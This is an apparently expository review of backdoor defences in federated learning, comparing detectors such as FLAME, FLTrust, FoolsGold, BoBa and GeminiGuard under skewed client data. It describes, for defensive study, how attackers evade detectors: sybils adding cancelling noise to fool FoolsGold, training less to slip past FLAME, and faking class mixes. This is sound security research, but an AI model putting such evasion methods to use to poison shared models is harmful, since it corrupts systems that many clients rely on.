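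A detector can also compare clients with a reference. FL-Defender builds a list of distances for each client, as FLAME does, but from the last layer only. It then takes the median of each entry as its model of an honest client. When Ye and colleagues plotted the lists for noisy images and for quantity skew, honest and malicious clients formed clearly separate groups, but the defence failed. The medians of different entries can come from different clients, some of them malicious, so the combined reference may not resemble any honest client.

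### A clean dataset on the server

*FLTrust* (2020) avoids relying on a majority of clients. The server collects a small dataset of its own, the root dataset, and trains on it in every round to produce a reference update $g_0$. Client $i$'s trust score is

$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right),$$

where $g_i$ is its update. The server rescales all updates to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, using the trust scores as weights. An update that points away from the server's own gets no weight, and a client gains nothing by enlarging its update.

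The FLTrust experiments used only 100 root examples. With a representative root dataset and a fifth of clients malicious, the backdoor succeeded at most 3% of the time on six datasets, although most of them had moderate label skew. FLTrust also has a guarantee that holds for any number of malicious clients, but the proof assumes that the root data and every client's data come from the same distribution.

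A biased root dataset can make FLTrust fail even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 18% with a balanced root dataset and 21% when 60% of the root images came from one class. At 80%, the error reached 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. With that root dataset, attack success was 0%, but only because the model had learned nothing. FLTrust thus tolerated a total variation distance of 0.5 between the root dataset and the overall data, but not 0.7.

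Honest clients can also have unusual data. In the earlier scene example, a root dataset of buildings and streets would give two of the three honest clients a trust score of zero and the malicious client 0.63, if the scores were computed from the biases alone. Even a representative root dataset does not solve this, because the update from a client with two classes may point in a quite different direction from the update of a server with all of them. Ye and colleagues found that FLTrust detected only 45–55% of malicious clients on non-IID data and that attack success stayed above 92%.

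Those results came from different tests than the original ones, so the two don't necessarily conflict. In *FLTrust*, each client took one local step per round, and the attacker multiplied its updates by the number of clients. The rescaling step neutralises that multiplication. Ye and colleagues used a different attack, and their clients made three passes over the data, which gave the clients' models much more time to drift apart.

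### Deciding whom to exclude

The last step of detection uses the scores to select clients. FLTrust applies a fixed threshold, a cosine similarity of zero, and Multi-metrics keeps a fixed number of clients. Neither rule adapts to how much honest clients differ.

FLAME and FreqFed make clustering at least partly adaptive by using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups, determines how many there are and labels everything else an outlier. Earlier methods always made two clusters and removed the smaller one. *FLAME* argues that this approach discards many honest clients when there is no attack, and that an attacker can exploit the fixed number of clusters by planting several different backdoors at once.

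FLAME requires its cluster to contain more than half of the clients and excludes all clients outside it. FreqFed keeps the largest cluster. Both rules assume that honest clients are in the majority and that they resemble each other enough to form the main group. Label skew can make honest clients too different from each other to form that group.

After filtering out suspicious updates, FLAME shortens any accepted update that is longer than $S_t$, the median length of all updates. It then averages the accepted updates and adds random noise with standard deviation $\lambda S_t$ to the shared model, where $\lambda$ is a constant. The noise is meant to erase any backdoor the filter missed.

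### Nine detectors on six datasets

In a study published in December 2025, Ye and colleagues tested seven of the detectors described above (FLAME, FreqFed, FLTrust, FoolsGold, FLDetector, CrowdGuard and FLShield), along with Multi-metrics and FL-Defender, on six datasets. Five contain images, with handwritten characters in EMNIST and FEMNIST and small photographs in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10. The sixth is the table of loan applications.

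The default setup had 100 clients; 25 took part in each round, and 30% of participants were malicious. Each client made three passes over its data. A malicious client poisoned a fifth of its data with the distributed backdoor attack, which splits a trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece. Ye and colleagues counted a defence as successful if attack success fell below 20% and main-task accuracy was at most three percentage points lower than with plain averaging.

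The table summarises the results under skew. Percentages are attack success rates.

| Defence | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Whole updates | Mostly succeeded; 91.9% on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
| FreqFed | Slow waves in the updates | Mostly succeeded; 93.5% on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
| FLDetector | Predicted and actual updates | Mostly succeeded; 96.3% on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
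| FLShield | Loss for each class | Failed under severe label skew, above 93% |
| FoolsGold | Last layers | Failed under label skew, above 92% |
| CrowdGuard | Hidden layers | Failed under label and quantity skew, above 90% |
| FLTrust | Updates and the server's own | Failed throughout, above 92% |
| FL-Defender | Last layers | Failed, above 95% under label skew |
| Multi-metrics | Summed distances | Generally failed, above 90% |

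These failures are not near misses. In most of them, the backdoor worked almost every time.

FLDetector needs several rounds of history before it can flag any client, so the backdoor enters the model early and fades only slowly once detection begins. Ye and colleagues therefore judged it by its true positive rate, the share of malicious clients it caught, instead of by attack success. An operator who needs a safe model from the start might judge it more harshly.

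For the other defences, a true positive rate above 95% was generally enough. With seven or eight malicious clients per round, a 95% rate means missing about one every three rounds. That is evidently tolerable, probably because honest updates dilute the occasional malicious one.

### Which skew does most damage

Label skew was the most harmful single kind of non-IID data. The defences did worse at $\alpha = 0.1$ than at $\alpha = 0.5$, and worse with two classes per client than with three. Even a defence that succeeded in all four settings caught fewer malicious clients in the more skewed ones.

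Feature skew had little effect on the defences, but the tests were easy. The Gaussian noise was too mild to change much, as the section on updates explained. Most defences also succeeded on FEMNIST, where clients differ in handwriting. Ye and colleagues suspect this was because recognising characters is a simple task.

Quantity skew mainly hurt FLAME, FreqFed and CrowdGuard, while FoolsGold still succeeded. The erratic models of small honest clients affected CrowdGuard, and the weak backdoor signal of small malicious clients affected FLAME and FreqFed.

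On the loan data, which mix several kinds of skew, only FoolsGold and FL-Defender succeeded. Both examine the model's last layer, which label skew did not disturb because the shares of good and bad loans vary little between US states. Ye and colleagues conclude that mixed skew is harder for defences in general. But the loan experiment also used a different type of data, a different model and 51 clients instead of 100, so it cannot isolate the effect of mixing.

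The difficulty of the task also mattered. Results were slightly worse on CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. On CINIC-10, which has the same number of classes as CIFAR-10 and 4.5 times as many images, the defences failed in almost every case. Larger networks also led to more failures.

On CINIC-10, FLShield failed even when the data were IID, and plots for four other detectors show honest and malicious clients overlapping in the same setting. Ye and colleagues suggest that on a harder task, local training moves clients in inconsistent directions even when their data are alike. If so, non-IID data are only one source of spread among honest clients, and removing the skew would not be enough to make these detectors reliable.

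### Where FLAME breaks down

To find the point of failure, Ye and colleagues increased the skew in small steps, lowering the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 and the number of classes per client from ten to one. On CIFAR-10, FLAME became ineffective once $\alpha$ fell below 0.4. For splits by class, they put the boundary at one class per client.

These two boundaries do not agree on how much label skew FLAME can survive. For ten balanced classes, the average total variation distance between a client and the whole dataset is about:

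| Split | Mean distance | Is FLAME effective? |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.46 | Yes |
| $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0.50 | Boundary |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.71 | No |
| Two classes per client | 0.80 | Yes |

FLAME thus survives the split with the greatest average skew in the table and fails at a milder one.

Ye and colleagues explain the difference with plots of the clients' distance lists, reduced to two dimensions. With two classes per client, the honest clients formed one group and the malicious ones lay further out. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the groups were less distinct, but HDBSCAN still detected the malicious clients because it excludes every client that does not fit the main cluster. At $\alpha = 0.1$, some malicious clients had distance lists close to those of honest clients, and the filter accepted them.

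The way the splits are built may explain this. With two classes per client, every client has the same number of images, 500 on average, divided equally between its classes. Any two clients share no class about 62% of the time and one class about 36% of the time. Honest clients are therefore all far from one another in much the same way, so their distance lists look alike.

In a Dirichlet split, clients differ in both their number of classes and their number of images. At $\alpha = 0.1$, clients have 500 images on average, but roughly one in ten has fewer than 50. A malicious client with few images sends a weak backdoor signal, and an honest client with one dominant class can look more unusual than an attacker.

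The combination of uneven client sizes and uneven labels seems to defeat FLAME, though no experiment has separated the two. Uneven sizes cannot fully explain the failure, because FLAME still caught most attackers in the pure quantity-skew test on CIFAR-10, where client sizes varied even more.

FLAME's success with two classes per client also depends on how much the attacker trains. The defence worked when malicious clients made three, six or nine passes over their data, but failed when they made only one. More training moves the malicious model further from the shared one and makes it easier to detect, so an attacker could evade FLAME on this split by training less.

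*FLAME* itself reports a much better outcome. In its CIFAR-10 test, the filter also missed the poisoned models when the data were very skewed, but attack success stayed at 0% because the noise removed the backdoor. That test covered a single round, when the model was already close to convergence. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, malicious clients could contribute round after round, and noise that removes the backdoor after one round may not be enough when poisoned updates keep getting past the filter.

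Results for FreqFed also conflict. *FreqFed* reports 0% attack success on CIFAR-10 even when each client held a single class and up to 49% of clients were malicious. Its clients were split into ten groups, with the same main class within each group, so every honest client had others like it. The attacker also typically poisoned half of its data rather than a fifth, which should make the attack easier to detect.

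### One class per client

Ye and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 to test the extreme case described earlier. In this case, each honest client holds images from only one class, and malicious clients carry out an edge-case attack by giving rare images a false label.

Suppose an honest client holds only pictures of frogs and labels them "frog", while a malicious client holds pictures of a rare type of aircraft and labels them "truck". A third client that holds only pictures of cats can't tell which of the two is malicious, because neither its images nor the direction of its update provides evidence about frogs or aircraft.

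Eight of the nine defences failed. FLDetector and FLShield rated malicious clients as less suspicious than honest ones, because the malicious clients were more predictable and appeared to improve the model more.

The mix of clients in each round partly explains this. Of 25 participants, 17 or 18 were honest, which is fewer than two per class. The seven or eight malicious clients all held the same kind of images with the same false label, so they were by far the largest group with matching data. The shared model learned poorly from the honest clients, whose updates conflicted, and learned from the attackers instead. After that, the attackers' updates were easy to predict and their models had low losses on their own images.

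FoolsGold succeeded for the same reason. It penalises clients that resemble each other, and here the attackers did. Honest clients differed so much from one another that FoolsGold had little basis for penalising them.

This success depends on the attackers making no effort to look different. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* describes a simple way to do that. Two sybils with malicious updates $a_1$ and $a_2$ send

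$$v_1 = a_1 + \zeta \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_2 = a_2 - \zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is random noise. The updates now look unrelated, but the noise cancels when the server adds them. On handwritten digits, this defeated FoolsGold when it compared all parameters. Restricting the comparison to the most important tenth of the parameters stopped the attack, because the attacker had hidden the noise in parameters that did not affect the predictions. Restricting it to 1% made honest clients look like colluders too.

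A lone attacker is another problem, since it has no partner to resemble. FoolsGold did worst in exactly that case.

### Does detection have to fail?

From these results, Ye and colleagues conclude that detection before aggregation is "not capable of resisting backdoor attacks", and that better measurements or clustering could bring only marginal gains. Another 2025 study, *Robust Adversarial Defenses in Federated Learning*, reached the weaker conclusion that non-IID data make it harder for defences to preserve both accuracy and robustness.

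The main experiments used a single distributed attack, which gives each malicious client a different piece of the trigger. This probably makes the malicious updates less alike, a particular disadvantage for FoolsGold, which might do better against a single shared trigger. Ye and colleagues argue that one attack is enough because a defence that fails against a simple attack will do even worse against an advanced one, but this assumes that attacks differ only in strength. Adaptive attacks could make the strongest defences look worse than they do here. The experiments also fixed the trigger's size, its position and the target class.

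Malicious clients made up 30% of participants, three times the share in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues. That share is conceivable in a federation of ten hospitals, where it would mean three compromised members, but among a million phones it would mean 300,000. The experiments don't show how the defences perform when a much smaller share of clients is malicious.

The 20% threshold for success is arbitrary, but most of the reported failures had attack success rates above 90%, so a threshold of 50% would change few of them. The threshold matters more for the exact position of FLAME's boundary, where a small change in attack success can turn a success into a failure. The accuracy limit can also matter, since a defence that blocks every backdoor but lowers accuracy by four percentage points counts as a failure.

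The results for feature skew may be too favourable because the skew tested was mild. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their two tests, which used noise and differences in handwriting, are far from covering the real differences between clients' inputs. Clients with different cameras, buildings or weather could cause failures that did not appear in these tests.

They also argue that every detector must in principle have a breaking point, because at some level of heterogeneity honest and malicious clients become indistinguishable. This is convincing only for detectors that have no information beyond what the other clients have. A server with correctly labelled pictures of the rare aircraft could detect that "truck" is wrong, although an attacker can choose a subject for which the server is unlikely to have pictures. Even if every detector has a breaking point, real federations may not be heterogeneous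 enough to reach it.

Ye and colleagues' advice is more moderate than their conclusion. They recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield when clients' data differ only mildly, and personalised models, which each client adapts to its own data, when the data differ more. They did not test detectors built for skewed data, such as *BoBa* (2024), which infers the clients' data distributions to help find attackers. Their experiments do show that none of nine prominent detectors works across the range of splits that researchers commonly use, and that the best three fail badly at $\alpha = 0.1$.

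### Honest clients who are shut out

A detector can also fail by excluding honest clients. The usual measure of this is the true negative rate, the share of honest clients that the server keeps. Ding, Yang and Huang (2025), in *FedDLAD*, call the problem "benign exclusion" and say it threatens both robustness and fairness. Their defence includes a step to readmit wrongly excluded clients.

The threat to robustness is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the malicious share of clients before filtering, $t$ the true positive rate and $h$ the true negative rate. The malicious share of those that remain is

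$$p' = \frac{p(1-t)}{p(1-t) + (1-p)h}.$$

This is larger than $p$ whenever $t + h < 1$. If 30% of clients are malicious and a filter removes half of the honest ones but no attackers, the malicious share rises to 46%, which is worse than using no filter.

A test of FLAME on network traffic from household devices used 200 clients, 80 of them malicious. The attacker varied the amount of poisoned data from client to client to make malicious clients harder to separate from honest ones. *FLAME* reports a true positive rate of 5.7% and a true negative rate of 33.3%.

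*FLAME* calculates those figures using nonstandard definitions. Its true positive rate is the share of excluded clients that are malicious, and its true negative rate is the share of accepted clients that are honest. These rates imply that the filter excluded about five of the 80 malicious clients and 82 of the 120 honest ones, which gives a true negative rate of about 31% by the usual definition. Filtering therefore raised the malicious share of the remaining clients from 40% to roughly two-thirds. The backdoor succeeded every time with filtering alone, and clipping and noise reduced its success rate to 0%. In this test, the filter was counterproductive, and all of the protection came from clipping and noise.

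The same definitions can hide smaller errors. In another test with 100 clients, 40 of them attackers, *FLAME* reports a true positive rate of 95.2%. This equals 40/42, which implies that the filter excluded two honest clients along with the 40 attackers. The usual true negative rate would therefore be 58/60, or 96.7%, but *FLAME* reports 100%.

Rieger and colleagues report 100% for both rates in a wide range of tests of CrowdGuard, including some in which clients' data did not overlap at all. Ye and colleagues found attack success above 90% against the same defence under label skew, so CrowdGuard does not perform this well in every non-IID setting.

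FoolsGold treats similar updates as suspicious, so it should exclude honest clients most often when their data are alike. *FreqFed* reports that it reduced main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 77.6%, but only from 22.6% to 22.5% on comments from different Reddit users, whose data are less alike. Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that removes the most distant updates and averages the rest, has the opposite problem. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* found that it removes honest clients when they differ from each other more than sybils do.

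A high average true negative rate can also hide serious harm to a few honest clients. At a rate of 90%, the defence might exclude every honest client from one round in ten, which would do little harm, or it might exclude the same tenth of honest clients from every round. The second pattern is more likely on non-IID data, because a hospital with unusual patients has them in every round. The shared model would then learn nothing from that hospital, and average accuracy might hardly change if few of the test cases resemble its patients.

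## Defences designed for clients with different data

A server that compared the unusual hospital only with similar hospitals might not exclude it. Several recent defences make this kind of comparison. Others combine more than one signal, restrain the parameters that skew affects most, make the clients' data more alike, or avoid judging clients at all. Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing similarly reduce the differences between honest updates before the server applies a robust rule.

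Almost all of these defences did very well in their designers' own tests. Those tests used different attacks, data splits and proportions of malicious clients, so a defence with a lower reported attack success rate is not necessarily better.

### Comparing clients that hold the same classes

*BoBa* starts by inferring which classes each client holds. For each class $s$, the server adds up the gradient of the last layer's weights and reverses the sign, which gives

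$$u_s = \sum_j \big(\mathbf{1}[y_j=s] - p_s(x_j)\big)\, o_j ,$$

where $o_j$ is the sum of the features that the last layer receives for image $j$. In most networks these features cannot be negative, so images of class $s$ raise $u_s$ and all other images lower it. If $u_s$ is above a threshold, the server concludes that the client has plenty of class $s$. After many local steps, the update contains the sum of the gradients from all steps, and the server uses that sum.

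The server then compares clients in three steps:

1. It forms one group for each class from the clients that hold the class. Most clients hold several classes, so the groups overlap. The server removes members until the groups are about equally large and each client is in about the same number of them. In an example with 12 clients and ten classes, every client was in five groups, and the groups had five to seven members.
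2. Within each group, it finds the half of the members closest to each client by cosine similarity, and gives each of them a vote.
3. It gives a client with $K_i$ votes a weight proportional to $e^{K_i}$, rescales all updates to the same length and averages them. Clients that scored below the median in one round sit out the next.

Voting limits what attackers gain by sending identical updates, since an identical update gets no more votes than a near neighbour. But the weights grow exponentially with votes, so a client with five more votes than another counts about 148 times as much. A few clients can therefore dominate the average, and an honest client with rare data may contribute almost nothing even though it is not excluded.

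*BoBa* reports tests with 50 clients, five of them malicious, and ten participants per round. Across four attacks and three image datasets, its defence kept attack success at or below 0.9%, while success reached 96% with plain averaging. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70–72%, slightly higher than with plain averaging.

But the label skew in these tests was mild. The split divided 60% of the data evenly among the clients, sorted the rest by label, cut that part into 1,000 pieces and gave each client 20. If the pieces were assigned at random, the average total variation distance between a client's label distribution and that of the whole dataset was about 0.10, compared with 0.46 for a Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 0.5$. Sorting and cutting all the data this way would raise the distance to only about 0.25. Rounds also had one attacker on average, and about 5% of rounds had three or more, so attackers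 could rarely outvote the honest members of a group.

The inference measures the labels that a client trains on, which are not always the true ones, and these tests may not reveal this weakness. In the scene example, the malicious client's bias update is positive only for "street", so the server would conclude that the client holds mainly street images and compare it with clients that really do. A push towards "street" looks normal among those clients, so the server would have to detect the attack from other changes in the update.

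Attackers can also fake the mix of classes they hold. In one test, they convinced the server that they had enough data for every class. This did not help them, because each client joins about the same number of groups whatever data it appears to hold. Attackers might be more dangerous if they all claimed the same rare class, which would put them in a group with few honest members. *BoBa* does not test this strategy, and notes that other adaptive strategies remain unexplored.

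A hospital may not want the server to know which diseases its patients have. Secure aggregation would hide this, but *BoBa* cannot work with it.

### Using several signals at once

GeminiGuard, which Lyu and colleagues propose in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, examines both the parameters of a client's model and the model's behaviour. The server works through four steps:

1. Describe each client by its model's parameters, its total cosine similarity to the other clients and its total distance from them.
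2. Cluster these descriptions, choosing the number of clusters that separates them best, and drop any client too far from every cluster's centre.
3. Run the remaining models on about 50 clean samples and record the activity in their hidden layers.
4. Compute the average distance $d_i$ between client $i$'s activity and that of the others, and weight its update in proportion to $e^{1/(\tau d_i)}$, where $\tau$ is a constant.

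GeminiGuard's second step keeps all clusters, while FLAME's filter keeps only the main one. Honest clients with different data can therefore form separate groups and still take part. A tight group of attackers would also pass this step, so GeminiGuard relies on the comparison of hidden layers to reduce their weight.

Lyu and colleagues used 100 clients, a fifth of them malicious, with ten participating in each round. They tested three kinds of label skew, as well as noisy images and quantity skew. On CIFAR-10, none of the five backdoor attacks succeeded more than 1.0% of the time against their defence in any setting. With the nine other defences, attack success was mostly below 10% on IID data, but often 10–30% on skewed data and sometimes far higher.

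These tests seem to have been easier than those of Ye and colleagues. Against the distributed attack on CIFAR-10, FLTrust let through at most 18% in these tests but more than 92% in theirs. A defence that lets through 1% here could therefore do much worse in their experiments.

One of the splits is also hard to interpret because it gives each client two classes, and the tweets in the text dataset have only two, positive and negative. Every client should then have both, as with IID data. Yet without an attack, accuracy was 71.0% on this split and 78.7% on IID data, so the split must have differed from IID in some way that the description leaves out.

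GeminiGuard needs clean samples on the server, but they do not have to come from the clients' task. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 samples with images from CIFAR-100, the highest attack success in one test rose only from 0.6% to 0.9%. GeminiGuard took 1.3 to 3.5 times as long to compute as plain averaging. They did not test either signal alone, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

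GeminiGuard still reduced attack success sharply when tested against an attacker who knows the defence and trains its model to keep both its update and its hidden-layer activity close to the honest average. On skewed data, though, the honest average may be far from every honest client, as in the scene example, where the honest updates are long but cancel out. Staying close to the average is therefore only one way for an attacker to look honest, and it may not be the best.

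### Training the detector

FLBuff, the defence proposed in *Buffer is All You Need* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), trains a detector on examples of honest and malicious updates. It relies on the idea that skew spreads honest updates out in all directions, while a backdoor moves malicious updates in one direction. If the detector leaves a wide enough gap between the two groups on IID data, honest updates can spread out under skew without reaching the malicious group.

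The server runs each client's model on a few clean samples and records the output of the second-to-last layer. An encoder $g$, itself a neural network, turns these outputs into a new list of numbers. During training, for two honest examples $b_i$ and $b_j$ and malicious examples $m_z$, the loss is

$$L_{ij} = -\log \frac{e^{g(b_i)\cdot g(b_j)/\tau}}{e^{g(b_i)\cdot g(b_j)/\tau} + \sum_z e^{g(b_i)\cdot g(m_z)/\tau}} .$$

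It is low when the encodings of honest examples are similar to each other and unlike those of malicious ones. In use, the server measures the distances between clients' encodings. For each client, it gives one vote to each of the nearest half of the other clients, then converts the votes into weights with an exponential function, much as *BoBa* does.

The detector's training examples all came from clients with IID data and from a single attack, BadNets. Lyu and colleagues then tested it against four attacks under the five kinds of skew used to test GeminiGuard. Attack success was at most 1.4%. It was at most 1.9% against an attacker who kept both its update and its second-to-last layer close to the honest average.

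This is better evidence than a test on the kind of data used for training, because the detector had not been trained on skewed data or on three of the four attacks. The geometric idea is less convincing for an individual client. A client with only street images also moves in one direction, which may be much the same as the direction of an attacker who relabels images as "street". The voting also assumes that most clients are honest.

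The server also needs training examples. Real clients are not labelled as malicious or benign, so the server would probably have to create these examples by simulating a federation and attacking it. This takes more data and computing power than obtaining the few clean samples needed later.

### Weighing parameters by importance

Skew and backdoors do not affect all parameters equally. Huang, Ye and colleagues, in *Fisher Calibration for Backdoor-Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, measure how important each parameter is for a given set of data, using an approximation to the Fisher information:

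$$I_v(D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x, w)}{\partial w_v}\right)^2\right].$$

A parameter $w_v$ is important for the data $D$ if small changes to it strongly affect the probability of the correct label. The method computes this once on client $k$'s own data $D_k$ and once on a small clean dataset $U$, then takes the difference:

$$H_{k,v} = |I_v(D_k) - I_v(U)| .$$

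A large difference can come from poisoned data or from skew in an honest client's data. Huang and colleagues use $H_{k,v}$ in two places to restrain both, without trying to separate them.

During local training, the client adds the penalty $\lambda \sum_v H_{k,v}\,(w_v - w_v^{\text{old}})^2$ to its loss, where $w_v^{\text{old}}$ is the parameter's previous value and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Parameters that matter for the client's data but not for the clean data, or the reverse, therefore change less. After training, the server adds up each client's differences, rescales the totals to the range 0 to 1, and gives clients with larger totals less weight.

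The main experiments used ten clients, three of them malicious, and a Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.5. The table shows what each part contributed (% of triggered images given the attacker's answer):

| Parts in use | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.3 | 66.8 |
| Clients' penalty only | 12.0 | 29.9 |
| Server's weights only | 98.5 | 51.4 |
| Both | 11.0 | 12.1 |

The attack success rates near 10% are better than they look, because the formula used here includes images that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, even a model with no backdoor would score about 10%.

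On MNIST, nearly all the protection comes from the penalty, which the clients apply themselves. An attacker who controls their own training can leave it out, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop such an attacker. It works against attackers who can poison data but still run the prescribed training software.

The server's weights contribute little on MNIST, probably because they vary too little between clients. With the usual sigmoid function, the client with the largest total still gets 54% as much weight as the one with the smallest. A steeper function could exclude attackers more effectively, but it would also give less weight to honest clients with unusual data.

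The method tolerates many attackers of this limited kind. With half of the clients malicious, attack success was 12.7% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and 28.9% on CIFAR-10, though it reached 43.7% on MNIST. The method reduced accuracy only slightly, from 64.5% to 62.9% on CIFAR-10 with three malicious clients.

### Synthetic images as a reference

A server without clean data can generate some. Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, in *SD-CSFL*, use the image generator Stable Diffusion to make artistic pictures of each class, with exaggerated effects and bold brushstrokes. The server runs every client's model on these pictures and computes its average entropy. For one picture with class probabilities $P_1, \dots, P_C$, the entropy is

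$$-\sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c \log P_c ,$$

which is high when the model is uncertain. The server excludes clients with unusually high or low scores.

Entropy is useful under label skew because it does not depend on which classes a model favours. In the drift example, ten local steps raised the combined probability of each honest client's two classes to 86%. All three honest clients would have an entropy of 1.20, even though their updates point in very different directions. But a client with balanced data would stay at 1.79, so clients with different degrees of skew would still have different entropies.

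Alharbi and colleagues keep only clients whose scores fall between the 30th and 70th percentiles. In a test with 30 clients, 40% of them malicious, they report catching every attacker and wrongly excluding 17% of honest clients at $\alpha = 0.9$, or 20% at $\alpha = 0.5$.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the rule, which keeps 12 of the 30 clients whatever their scores. If it excludes all 12 attackers, it must also exclude six of the 18 honest clients, which is a third. The reported 20% would be correct if it were a share of all 30 clients.

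The rule excludes the nine clients with the highest scores and the nine with the lowest, so it can exclude all 12 attackers only if at least three of them are among the nine lowest. But Alharbi and colleagues explain that backdoored models have higher entropy than honest ones. If every attacker scored above every honest client, the rule would catch nine attackers, miss three and exclude half of the honest clients.

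A statistical guarantee limits the share of honest clients that the server wrongly excludes in a round, but the limit is 60% at the recommended setting. The guarantee also assumes that honest clients are roughly interchangeable, which is doubtful when their data are skewed.

The backdoor tests used attacks designed to evade defences, but none tailored to this one. The main tests used only moderate skew, since $\alpha = 0.9$ gives an average total variation distance of about 0.36 for ten classes. Excluding the time to generate the pictures, the defence took 19 seconds per round, about half as long as FLAME.

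### Synthetic images as training data

Synthetic images can also make the clients' datasets more alike. In van Moergestel's *Improving Defenses against Backdoors in Federated Learning using Data Generation* (2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, each client trains a generative adversarial network on its own images before federated training begins. One part of the network generates images, another tries to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The client then generates images of the classes it lacks and adds them to its data. After that, the server can use an ordinary defence.

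The thesis used ten clients, four of them malicious. In the most skewed setting, 90% of a client's images came from one class. The table gives the results as percentages:

| Dataset and rule | Attack success, own data | Attack success, with generated images | Accuracy, own data | Accuracy, with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FLAME | 89.9 | 2.3 | 86.0 | 92.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FLAME | 91.3 | 8.4 | 68.5 | 75.2 |
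| CIFAR-10, FLAME | 98.3 | 18.7 | 30.5 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10, plain mean | 99.3 | 89.3 | 16.5 | 58.4 |

The results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are promising, because balancing the data made FLAME effective and the model more accurate. On CIFAR-10, balancing more than tripled the accuracy of plain averaging, but FLAME then halved that accuracy. The resulting model resists the backdoor better but classifies only 29% of images correctly, so it is of little practical use.

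The generated CIFAR-10 images were also extremely poor. Their Inception Score, which measures how recognisable and varied images are, was about 1, the lowest possible value. This is unsurprising if each client holds 5,000 images and 90% come from one class, because that leaves only about 56 images of each other class to learn from.

It is less clear why such poor images help FLAME. They may make honest updates more alike, even if they teach the model little about the real classes, and that would help a filter that looks for a main cluster. Dilution of the poisoned data explains only a small part of the benefit, because plain averaging still let through 89% of attacks.

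Using generated images can worsen results when a defence already works. With moderate skew on MNIST, they raised the attack success rate against FLAME from 0.6% to 4.0% and lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 94.3%. With a single malicious client and severe skew on CIFAR-10, they reduced attack success from 35.2% to 2.5%, but also reduced accuracy from 44.6% to 28.8%. The server's operator doesn't know how many clients are malicious, so they cannot easily decide whether the lower attack success is worth the lost accuracy.

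Training a generator on every client takes a lot of computation too, so van Moergestel limited the experiments to ten clients. It would be much harder on phones. The method also requires clients to balance their data as instructed, which malicious clients may not do. This is less of a problem than it is for Fisher calibration, because a client that refuses may stand out more once the honest clients have become alike.

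### Cleaning data on the client

Some defences avoid the problem of comparing clients by acting before training. *FL-PBM* has each client search its own data for poisoned images:

1. Insert a harmless trigger into the data, to provide a known pattern for comparison.
2. Reduce the images to the few directions in which they vary most, using principal component analysis.
3. Fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the result, and flag images that fit poorly or fall into unlikely groups.
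4. Remove the most suspicious images and blur the moderately suspicious ones, so that any trigger becomes harder to learn.

The method doesn't require clients to resemble each other, so differences in class proportions between clients don't directly interfere with it. Skew within a client can still matter. If a client has thousands of forest images and five of glaciers, the glaciers may look like anomalies, and the method might blur or remove the client's only examples of that class.

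*FL-PBM* reports that its defence reduces attack success by up to 95% compared with plain averaging and keeps accuracy above 90% in most experiments. However, the non-IID clients in its larger experiment also had less data.

The main objection to cleaning data on the client is that an attacker will not do it willingly. *FL-PBM* therefore runs the cleaning inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the device's owner cannot alter. This requires suitable hardware on every client. The protection must also cover training and sending the update, or an attacker could clean the data as required and then train on other data.

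*FedBAP* (2025) changes local training instead. It adds harmless perturbations to training images so that the model relies less on any trigger.

### Keeping part of the model personal

With personalised models, clients share only part of the model. For example, they might share the early layers while each client keeps its own last layer, where label skew causes the most disagreement. In the scene example, the client with buildings and streets could keep the biases that fit its data, and the malicious client's higher bias for "street" would not reach the other clients.

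The protection is only partial, because a backdoor can also use the shared layers. If these layers responded to a yellow square as they would to a street, an honest client whose own last layer recognises streets would give the attacker's answer, even though nobody tampered with that layer. A client that has never held a street image would be safer, since its last layer was never trained to give that answer.

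Personal layers also mean that the federation no longer produces one model for everybody, so personalisation does not solve the problem if that is the aim. A hospital with enough patients can train its own last layer, but one with few patients may overfit, and a new hospital has to train a last layer before it can use the shared model.

### Combining defences that fail in different ways

A defence that stops an attacker who is unaware of it may fail against one who adapts to it. *Hammer and Anvil* (September 2025) tested this with 20 clients and a Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 0.5$. Single defences failed against an adaptive attacker who controlled between one and four clients. Three combined defences withstood an adaptive attacker who controlled eight.

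A simplified model shows why combining helps. Let $d$ be the distance between a malicious update and the honest ones. A filter removes the update if $d$ is larger than some value $a$. Clipping and noise erase the backdoor if $d$ is smaller than some value $b$. Against the filter alone, the attacker can succeed by making a small change, and against noise alone, by making a large one. Against both, it needs

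$$b \le d \le a ,$$

which is impossible if $b$ is greater than $a$. Avoiding one defence brings the attacker within reach of the other.

Two defences that rely on the same signal, such as unusual update directions, would not help in this way, because an attacker who evades one has probably evaded the other. GeminiGuard's two signals may complement each other less than a filter and noise do, because both signals compare a client with the other clients. An attacker who closely imitates honest clients could evade both.

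Skewed data makes the combination harder to tune. Honest updates spread further apart, so the server must raise $a$ to avoid excluding them. It must then also raise $b$ by clipping more tightly or adding more noise, both of which reduce accuracy. FLAME, which combines a filter with clipping and noise, failed on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$, so a combined defence that works at $\alpha = 0.5$ may fail under more severe skew.

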